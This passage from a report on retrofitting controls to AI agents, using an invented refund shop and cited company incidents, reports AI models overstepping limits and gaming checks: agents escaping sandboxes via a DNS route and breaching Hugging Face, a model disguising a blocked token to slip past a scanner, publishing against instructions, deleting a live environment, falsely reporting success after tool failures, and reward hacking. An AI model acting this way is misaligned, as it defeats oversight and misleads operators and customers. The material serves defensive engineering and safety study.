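Refunds stop if the shop revokes the key before moving the traffic to the gateway. If the shop moves the traffic but never revokes the key, the agent can still use it to bypass the gateway.

The watching period has to be longer than most people would guess. A program that uses the key at random about once a month has a 63% chance of not using it for two weeks, and a 5% chance of not using it for 90 days. Scheduled jobs are easier to catch, since five weeks will include every monthly one, but the shop may find a year-end job only by checking the calendar. The shop can shorten the wait by suspending the key for an hour while engineers are on duty, then for a day, then permanently. If something breaks, the fix is to give that one program a narrow temporary key, because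 restoring the old key for everyone would reopen the route.

### How agents react to a refusal

Agents often recover when a tool call is refused. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a policy gate on agents doing simulated customer service. The gate refused at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and in 131 of 1,368 retail trials. Agents still completed 76.5% of the airline trials with a refusal and 82.4% of the retail ones, and some of the trials they failed might have failed without the gate.

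Sometimes a gate blocks legitimate work because the rule itself is at fault. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate each customer first. Applied literally, the rule would have blocked the two look-up tools that the agent needs for authentication, so the compiler exempted them. In an airline case, a booking failed on a data-format error, and the gate refused the retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation, so the agent handed the case to a person. Refusing makes sense if the retry might differ from what the customer approved, but at the shop the same rule would send every brief fault to staff. An approval could instead cover an identical retry with the same idempotency key.

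A false report of success is harder to notice. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model 688 requests for which the tool returned nothing usable. When the tool returned an error status, the model never misreported the outcome under their standard prompt. When the tool returned "ok" with a redacted value, the model misreported the outcome 45.3% of the time, usually by presenting a value it didn't have. A gateway should therefore never answer a refused request with "ok" and an empty result.

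An error status doesn't always prevent false reports. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on multi-step tasks with deliberate faults. After a permission error, the agents reported the failure in 78.1% of runs, made up an answer in 15.3%, and found the right answer another way in 6.6%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses even when the model could see the failure. In the first three models it tested, the rate reached 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice and was near zero under neutral prompts. The tasks also differed between prompts, so the wording may not be the only cause. Still, the shop should remove any standing instruction such as "always end by confirming the refund".

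Models also differ in how they respond when a tool refuses. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), when a search tool refused to answer unanswerable questions, three agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The shop should retest how its agent responds to refusals whenever it changes the model.

### What a refusal should say

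*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and added a hint, using five Qwen models on simulated customer service tasks. The fuller message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised recovered actions from 34 to 48. Task success rose for the four smaller models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each task ran only once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

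At the shop, a refusal might read: "Error. The €620 refund was not paid. Rule: original card only, version 2. Do not request another refund on this order. Tell the customer that staff will reply by noon tomorrow." This gives the agent the outcome, the rule, and a permitted next step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in most sessions returns only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. A fixed message gives the agent less information for correcting its next attempt, but it also reveals less to a fraudster who is probing the rules. The shop could include its card rule in the refusal and leave out its fraud score.

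The shop can also make the agent state the outcome. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to say whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, and misreporting fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The payment ledger is still the better check. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared the task complete in at least 99% of disrupted runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The harness should send a refund confirmation only after it finds the payment in the ledger.

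### Repeated refusals

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a restriction can lead an agent to take a path nobody anticipated, and Anthropic has recorded agents trying to get around obstacles in ways their users hadn't authorised. Each run therefore needs a limit on repeated refusals.

In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that retried a persistently failing call three or more times reached the right result in only 10.9% of runs, so stopping such an agent loses little. These agents mostly admitted failure, so retrying is more a sign that an agent is stuck than that it is dishonest. Besides the limit of two attempts on a refused order, the shop could end a run after three refusals of any kind and pass the case to staff with a list of what the agent has already done.

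Claude Code counts consecutive blocked actions, and any allowed action resets the count. A refund agent that looked up an order between refused requests would never reach the limit of three in a row, so the shop should count the total for the run. Anthropic originally had Claude Code end an unattended run at that limit, but according to the current manual, the blocked action doesn't execute and the agent keeps working. The refund agent works unattended, so its harness has to end the run.

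The shop should watch four rates: runs with any refusal, runs that reach the limit, confirmations with no payment behind them, and refunds just below a threshold. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the software company Gusto found refusals in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions. The airline and retail trials had similar shares, but the tasks were too different to treat that figure as a norm. The shop's own log-only trial gives a better baseline.

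The shop should also track how many runs complete the customer's request, because a rule can look successful by blocking everything. Sankar and colleagues tested a policy that let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. If completed refunds drop like this, the shop should demote the rule or narrow it.

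### When the gateway fails or slows down

If the gateway can't give a verdict, the shop has to choose between failing closed, which refuses the action, and failing open, which lets it through. Claude Code fails closed when its classifier returns no verdict. LEANGUARD does the same when a fact it needs is missing or malformed, so that missing evidence never counts as permission. But failing closed means a small change elsewhere can block a whole type of action. If a developer renames the order database's price field, a rule that reads it will refuse every refund. The early sign is a jump in refusals with "missing data" as the reason.

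When the gateway is down, letting small refunds through unchecked can be cheaper than having staff pay them by hand. The agent pays about 37 refunds under €50 in an hour. At the assumed 1% error rate and €25 per error, leaving them unchecked costs about €9, while paying them by hand would take staff nearly two hours and cost €56. This estimate covers only ordinary errors, and a fraudster who can overload the gateway can choose when it fails. To limit losses, the shop could keep an emergency key that allows at most €50 per refund and €1,500 an hour in total. The payment service has to enforce those limits because the gateway is down, and the key should expire automatically so that it doesn't become another old route around the gateway.

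| Action | If the gateway can't decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Fail open, with a limit on the number of records | It changes nothing, but it can expose data |
| Refund under €50 | Fail open on the emergency key | Each error is small, and the key caps the total |
| Refund from €50 to €200 | Hold for an hour, then pass to staff | A short wait costs little |
| Refund above €200 | Fail closed | The customer is already waiting for a reviewer |
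| Change of payout details | Fail closed | One error can cost €2,000 |
| Refund confirmation | Wait until the ledger shows the payment | Otherwise customers hear of payments that never happened |

A gateway that works but is slow can also break things. If a run makes n tool calls one after another and each check takes d seconds, the checks add n × d seconds. If each check fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

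| Run | Added by 0.05-second checks | Added by 2-second checks | Chance of a failed check at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, 3 calls | 0.15 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.3% |
| Coding agent, 300 calls | 15 seconds | 10 minutes | 26% |

Six seconds would use up most of the ten seconds that the shop's web page waits. If every failed check ended the coding agent's run, a quarter of runs would end early even with a gateway that answers 99.9% of checks. One remedy is to skip slow checks on harmless calls, as Claude Code does for read-only actions. Another is to retry failed checks, but in only one place. If the harness, the gateway and the payment software each try three times, one refund can produce 27 calls to a service that is already failing.

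### Two controls that caused outages

On 2 July 2019 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, released a firewall rule in "simulate" mode, its name for log-only. A rule in this mode blocks nothing but still has to run (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). The rule contained a search pattern that could need an enormous number of steps, and it exhausted the processors handling web traffic across the whole network. The outage lasted 27 minutes, and at one point Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic.

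Cloudflare had tested whether the firewall rule blocked the right requests, but not how much processor time it used. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use. The company released ordinary software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a few customers, but it sent firewall rules worldwide in seconds to respond quickly to new attacks.

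The controls also slowed the recovery. Engineers had identified the firewall as the cause by 14:00, but didn't switch it off until 14:07. Their login system depended on the failing network, some of them had lost access because a security feature disabled credentials they rarely used, and few had practised the bypass. The shop's stop switch and the switch that turns off the gateway's rules must therefore work even if the gateway fails.

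CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it released an update to gather data on possible attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition behind the update listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Tests and earlier updates had accepted any value for the last input, so the software had never tried to read it. The new update checked that value, which made the software try to read the missing input and crashed Windows.

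CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing it protected only computers that hadn't yet received it. CrowdStrike had been releasing its main software in stages, but not these smaller updates.

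Neither incident involved an AI agent, but both companies treated changing a control as safer than changing software, and both changes were meant only to observe. Cloudflare decided to release its rules in stages as well, while keeping a fast route for responding to active attacks. CrowdStrike began releasing changes to a small group first, then to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period before each expansion.

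The shop could release a new gateway rule, even a log-only one, to 1% of runs, then 10%, then all of them. At 1%, or 12 runs a day, it would notice within hours if the rule crashed every run. By the 3/n rule, a fault in one run in 100 takes about 300 runs to show up reliably, which is 25 days at the first stage and two and a half at the second. The first stage can therefore be short, provided somebody checks processor time and delays as well as verdicts.

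### Exemptions and rollbacks with an end date

Suppose a courier loses a van full of parcels and the shop exempts that courier's refunds from review for the weekend. If nobody removes the exemption, a fraudster who later names that courier in a refund claim will also avoid review. The dashboard will still show the review rule as enforced, so the early sign of the problem is the share of large refunds that pass under an exemption.

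Anthropic's figures show how exemptions accumulate. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these permissions were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic published the figures to promote its automatic mode, which suspends the broadest permissions until the user switches to another mode.

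Every exemption needs a named owner, a reason, an exact scope and an expiry date that the gateway enforces. The courier exemption could cover a list of order numbers and end on Monday at 09:00. Extending it should require a new decision.

A rollback also needs an owner and an expiry date, but the rule shouldn't switch back on automatically when that date arrives. If the shop returns a faulty rule to log-only mode on Friday, enforcing the same rule two weeks later would repeat the outage. On the expiry date, the owner should have to release a corrected version, replace the rule with a simpler limit, or hand the affected actions to staff. Emergency access shouldn't lapse unnoticed, as Cloudflare's engineers discovered, so the shop should test it every month.

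### A release checklist

The shop should set its limits before the release and allow for random variation. If the trial predicted four refusals a day, a day with eight or more will occur about once every 20 days even if nothing is wrong, and a day with 12 or more about once in three years. Eight refusals in a day are therefore a reason to wait and investigate, while 12 are a reason to reverse the release. The other limits in the table are proposals for the invented shop.

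A control should widen only after every measure has stayed in the "widen" column for a week or 300 runs, whichever takes longer. If even one measure is in the "hold" column, the widening stops. Reversing means going back to the previous stage, except that payout changes go to staff.

| Measure | Widen | Hold | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments missing from the audit trail | None | Any | Close the old route; reversing wouldn't help |
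| Refusals per day, with four expected | Up to 7 | 8 to 11 | 12 or more |
| Runs ended by repeated refusals | Below 1% | 1% to 5% | Above 5% |
| Confirmations without a payment | None | One; staff correct it | Two in a day; also stop automatic confirmations |
| Completed runs, compared with the same weekday before | Down by less than 2% | Down by 2% to 10% | Down by more than 10% |
| Checks with no verdict | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1% | Above 1% for five minutes |
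| Time added to the slowest 5% of runs | Below 1 second | 1 to 5 seconds | Above 5 seconds |
| Requests waiting for review | Within the promised time | Late once | Late two days running, with no extra reviewers |
| Exemptions and rollbacks past their date | None | Any | End the exemption, or decide on the rollback that day |
| Last rehearsal of the reversal, with the gateway off | Under five minutes, within the past month | Slower or older | Not applicable |

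## What did companies stop when they added controls to agents in use?

The refund shop is invented, so nobody has tested its release limits. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have each described adding controls to agents they were already using internally. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of the agents' work while they added the controls, though Amazon doesn't appear to have halted any.

### OpenAI's long-running model

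One of OpenAI's unreleased models can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of it.

One task was a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, an office chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's rules, which were to post publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where earlier models had given up, and then published. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

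In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, which then split and disguised the token until the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, just as ten refunds of €195 each can pass a €200 per-refund limit.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When the monitor pauses a run, it alerts the user, who can let the run continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task well but also wants it finished, so when outsiders could be affected, a company might prefer to have a second person decide.

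Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It gives no counts, and it notes that a replayed model won't always repeat an action. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, but few people would call it low severity if the machine had also been handling customers' refunds.

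OpenAI then restored limited internal access. It doesn't say how long the pause lasted, but by 20 July 2026 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately strict, and engineers have since tuned it to interrupt less. A log-only trial takes the opposite approach, interrupting nothing at first. Starting strict makes sense when the users are a limited group of employees who can wait, but at the shop, false alarms would keep customers waiting.

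### After the Hugging Face breach

Monitoring alerts prevent harm only if someone is responsible for acting on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that a monitoring alert on 27 June didn't stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several signs.

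OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the breach, the company paused inference (running a trained model to get its output) for its most advanced models in research clusters, wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company restored a more limited and secure path for executing code "fairly quickly". Engineers then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

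A company can restore part of the work through a single restricted path before anyone has examined every workload. After an emergency stop, the shop could similarly restart the agent with a key that allows only refunds under €50 to the original card. The agent could then handle up to 900 of the shop's 1,200 daily refunds, and staff could process the rest by hand while engineers checked the other tools.

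OpenAI set its strictest requirements for cybersecurity work and for anything involving Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking capabilities. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first, because that research supplies the additional evidence about model behavior that it wanted before going ahead with larger training runs. A company that restored its most profitable work first would be running that work before it had finished testing the controls.

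For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer-facing products continued. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause.

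Those two weeks don't measure how long it takes to add monitoring, because OpenAI might have paused even without the breach. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Its safety policy had also committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level of cyber capability, and Astra appeared to be near that level.

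### Who has to act on an alert

Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and left some runs with tools unmonitored, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also notes. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

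OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas the evaluation had continued by default after the June alert.

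If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come after an hour, which is far too slow for the refund agent. If the agent issued a faulty €195 refund every two seconds, that hour would cost the shop €351,000. The shop should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards, since pausing for a false alarm would cost far less. Researchers have more reason to investigate first, because their sandbox should contain most of the damage and interrupting a training run may be expensive.

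OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the inference it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. If the shop spent €2,000 a month running its model, the same rate would add €400. The shop could probably pay less, because most of its runs have three or four tool calls, which a gateway can check with ordinary rules.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through the expanded system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been ample time to stop the agents. But the engineers expanded the system after the incident, knowing what had gone wrong, so the replay is an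 easier test than a new attack would be. It also doesn't test whether people would act on the alert. The June alert came weeks before the breach, but the evaluation continued.

### The 11-day pause in September

A new incident tested the monitoring on 20 September. A research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to contact search engines directly and failed. It then found that the environment's DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, was passing queries outside the environment, and used the service to send questions to a public chatbot.

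Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as intended, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). If the alert had the highest priority, the 30 minutes allowed for a decision had run out about two hours before the run was cancelled.

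Detection had clearly improved since June, but stopping the run was still slow. A company that rehearses only its alerts won't discover this delay. The shop could plant a harmless forbidden request each month and time how long the payment service takes to refuse the agent's key. It should also check that somebody on the night shift can cancel a run without waiting for an engineer.

OpenAI then paused RL training and internal inference of its most advanced models. It kept some capable models running to test the repairs. Teams of agents built on the company's strongest models for cybersecurity attacked isolated copies of its infrastructure. They tried to reach the internet, cross internal boundaries and exchange messages with agents they were meant to be cut off from.

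OpenAI had already replaced live internet access during training with an "offline world" of stored web pages, where a model can practise searching and browsing without touching a real site, but it had kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, and that these gave them limited internet access. Adding oversight can therefore open a route out of the sandbox, because logs have to leave it. The shop's log collector should accept records from the agent's machine and relay nothing else.

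OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It patched software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Diario TI reports that OpenAI won't resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

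OpenAI also changed what it requires before work can continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argued that no developer should continue a frontier RL run without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls a safety case an aspiration, but it has since made large-scale attacks by its own agents part of the evidence it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

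According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. By then, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. In August, OpenAI had required the new system only for Astra's tool use and for tool-based training and evaluations of its stronger models.

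### Anthropic's freeze on changes

Anthropic trains models in RL environments, which are simulated tasks that award a score. In spring 2026, it was creating these environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a person had to judge every environment that the automated checks flagged, and that faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them. Some environments were misconfigured, and others allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task.

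In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and the review process, while each environment's builders tested and repaired it. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

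A freeze on changes is milder than a pause, because environments that work properly can stay in use while engineers work on a system that is no longer changing. The shop could freeze the refund agent's model, instructions and tools during a log-only trial. Otherwise, if the agent were updated halfway through, the earlier results would come from a version the shop no longer runs. Urgent repairs would need an exception, and the trial might then have to start again.

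Even in the rebuilt process, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training too long. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. At the shop, a colleague could recheck a random tenth of the dismissed fraud alerts. Counting each reviewer's dismissals wouldn't be enough, because a high number might only mean that the detector raises many false alarms.

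Anthropic had used a more drastic remedy in February, when it saw signs of reward hacking while training its Mythos Preview model. It discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments before it resumed training. This worked because the training had changed only the model. The shop can return its agent's software to Monday's version, but that won't reverse the refunds the agent has paid since then.

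### Moving staff to security work

Also in early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection, and began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Roughly 150 product engineers and some researchers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams paused most new features, but the company left its existing agents running.

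Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, it took 25 to 37 person-years, not counting the researchers. A fixed return date would have been easier to plan around, but the engineers would have left whether or not they had finished.

Anthropic's work included reducing standing access to sensitive systems, blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, and making unexpected behaviour on its own machines easier to see. But Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that inventories only the agents on its own machines would likewise miss those running elsewhere.

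### Anthropic's summer pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, in an outside organisation's test environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones.

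During the pause it built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person doesn't have to act quickly because the run has already stopped, whereas OpenAI's rule for critical alerts gives people up to half an hour to decide while the run continues. Ending a test immediately does little harm, but stopping a refund run may leave it half finished, so at the shop the same classifier should end the run and create a task for staff to finish it.

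Anthropic also searched recent transcripts for earlier escapes. It found that models had used several misconfigurations, but that none of these had compromised a system outside the sandbox. It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and restarted them. External tests resumed under new rules, which include no internet access by default, sandbox checks before each evaluation, and continuous monitoring that can end the exercise.

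One of these rules is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The models in the July incidents had been told they had no internet access when they did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. Likewise, the shop's standing instructions should forbid refunds above €200 without approval rather than claim they are impossible when the key still permits them.

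Anthropic separately paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It added a similar classifier, modified so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better version of the classifier.

Anthropic stopped particular tests and environments without stopping all work on a model. These pauses are therefore compatible with its argument in August, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Readers learn little from "paused" or "didn't pause" unless they know which activity stopped.

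### Amazon's disputed outage

Amazon makes Kiro, a coding agent that its own engineers also use. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage the previous December. Jacobs gives a fuller account in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a live system without human intervention, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. This disrupted a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs, in parts of mainland China, for 13 hours.

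Amazon disputes parts of this. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, it said there had been one outage, in one of its 39 regions, and blamed "user error -- specifically misconfigured access controls". It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in the statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

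The number of incidents is also disputed. Three employees said another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. According to Jacobs, Amazon replied that the second incident affected no customer-facing services. Both sides could be right if Amazon counts only disruptions that customers could notice.

Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same fault. An engineer with the same access could indeed have deleted the environment by hand, just as a careless script could have sent the delete command in the PocketOS incident. But an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair, and would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system. If the anonymous sources are right, Amazon's explanation accounts for the permissions that made the deletion possible, but not for the agent's decision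 to delete.

Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and extra staff training. Peer review is useful whichever account of the cause is right, since a second person can question a risky change whoever proposed it. Requiring it may also correct the common habit of committing AI-written code without checking it, though a rule can't ensure that the check is careful. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. 96% of them said they didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

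Amazon doesn't appear to have suspended Kiro. It released new features for the agent on 18 February, and it had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

### The stops compared

| Case | What stopped | What continued | First controls described | Length of stop | Basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Internal access to the model | Not stated | Evaluations built from its failures | Not stated | Replayed cases, with only low-severity misses |
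| OpenAI, research after the breach | Frontier inference that could run code or reach the internet | Runs without those abilities | A restricted path for running code | Varied; some work still paused on 18 August | Each workload cleared individually |
| OpenAI, August training | RL on the latest models intended for release | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Hardened and tested research environments |
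| OpenAI, September | Frontier RL training and internal inference | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents on copies of its systems | Blocks on the DNS route | 11 days; permanent for one model | Patches, tighter networks, better monitoring and shutdown |
| Anthropic, April freeze | Changes to RL environments | Apparently, training in sound environments | A common specification and a new review process | About a month | New certification of each repaired environment |
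| Anthropic, staff reassignment | Most new product features | Existing products | Less standing access, blocked outbound traffic | Until early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | External tests of unreleased models; internal ones briefly | Customers' use of released models | A classifier that blocks, ends the task and alerts a person | Not stated | New controls, plus rules for outside testers |
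| Anthropic, summer training | Higher-risk RL environments | Other RL environments | A similar classifier | Several weeks; longer for some | The classifier, and a manual review for some |
| Amazon, Kiro | Nothing reported | Kiro's use and development | Peer review for production access, staff training | None reported | Not applicable |

No company in these cases reported stopping all its agents. The narrowest stops covered a single model or some training environments. The broadest, in September, covered RL training and internal inference of OpenAI's frontier models in general. Companies often resumed work one part at a time. Containment usually came early, as in the sequence for the refund agent, although OpenAI's account of its long-running model begins with evaluations.

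Averaging the lengths of these pauses would not give a reliable estimate of how long a retrofit takes. The 11-day pause followed two months of work on the same systems, and the month-long pause in April was partly spent rebuilding disorganized software. In several cases, most of the work resumed while the most difficult part stayed stopped. A company planning a pause should therefore set one date for the first work to resume and another for the last.

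### How far the cases apply elsewhere

Nearly all these facts come from the companies whose systems failed. They chose which incidents to describe and how severe to call them. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a reason to present their pauses as responsible, because both were heading for stock market listings, according to The Next Web. Some details are embarrassing enough to be believable, such as the automatic stop that failed in September and the flags that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed. The claims of success deserve more doubt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the patches OpenAI said it had made to its production safeguards.

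OpenAI's setting differs from the shop's in two ways. *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in research may not yet have completed their safety training, so they may misbehave more than a released model would. Pausing them also doesn't keep customers waiting. If the shop stopped its agent for 11 days, staff would have to pay about 13,200 refunds by hand, at a cost of €19,800. OpenAI's pauses probably cost far more than that in delayed research, but the company could absorb the delay internally. Amazon's case is closest to the shop's, since Kiro was changing a live service, but it has the least public detail.

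None of the companies had a comparison group. OpenAI retrained its long-running model and added the monitor before restoring access, so nobody can tell which change helped, or whether several quiet weeks would have followed anyway. Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments prevented worse incidents. In an experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then gave it simulated versions of recent security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Several of Anthropic's released models, and the same model before the extra training, misbehaved less. This supports removing faulty environments, but it doesn't show how many the April freeze removed that ordinary review would have missed.

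OpenAI brought its workloads back one at a time, so it could have compared those with the new monitor to those still waiting for it. A company with several similar workloads waiting can add the monitor to a random half first, keep the rest on the restricted path, and count the incidents, false alarms and completed tasks in both halves. OpenAI chose its order by priority and moved safety research first, which was sensible but made the early workloads unlike the later ones. The shop could run such a comparison on its refunds from €50 to €200, where a mistake costs about €100, but it shouldn't leave half its payout changes unprotected for an experiment.
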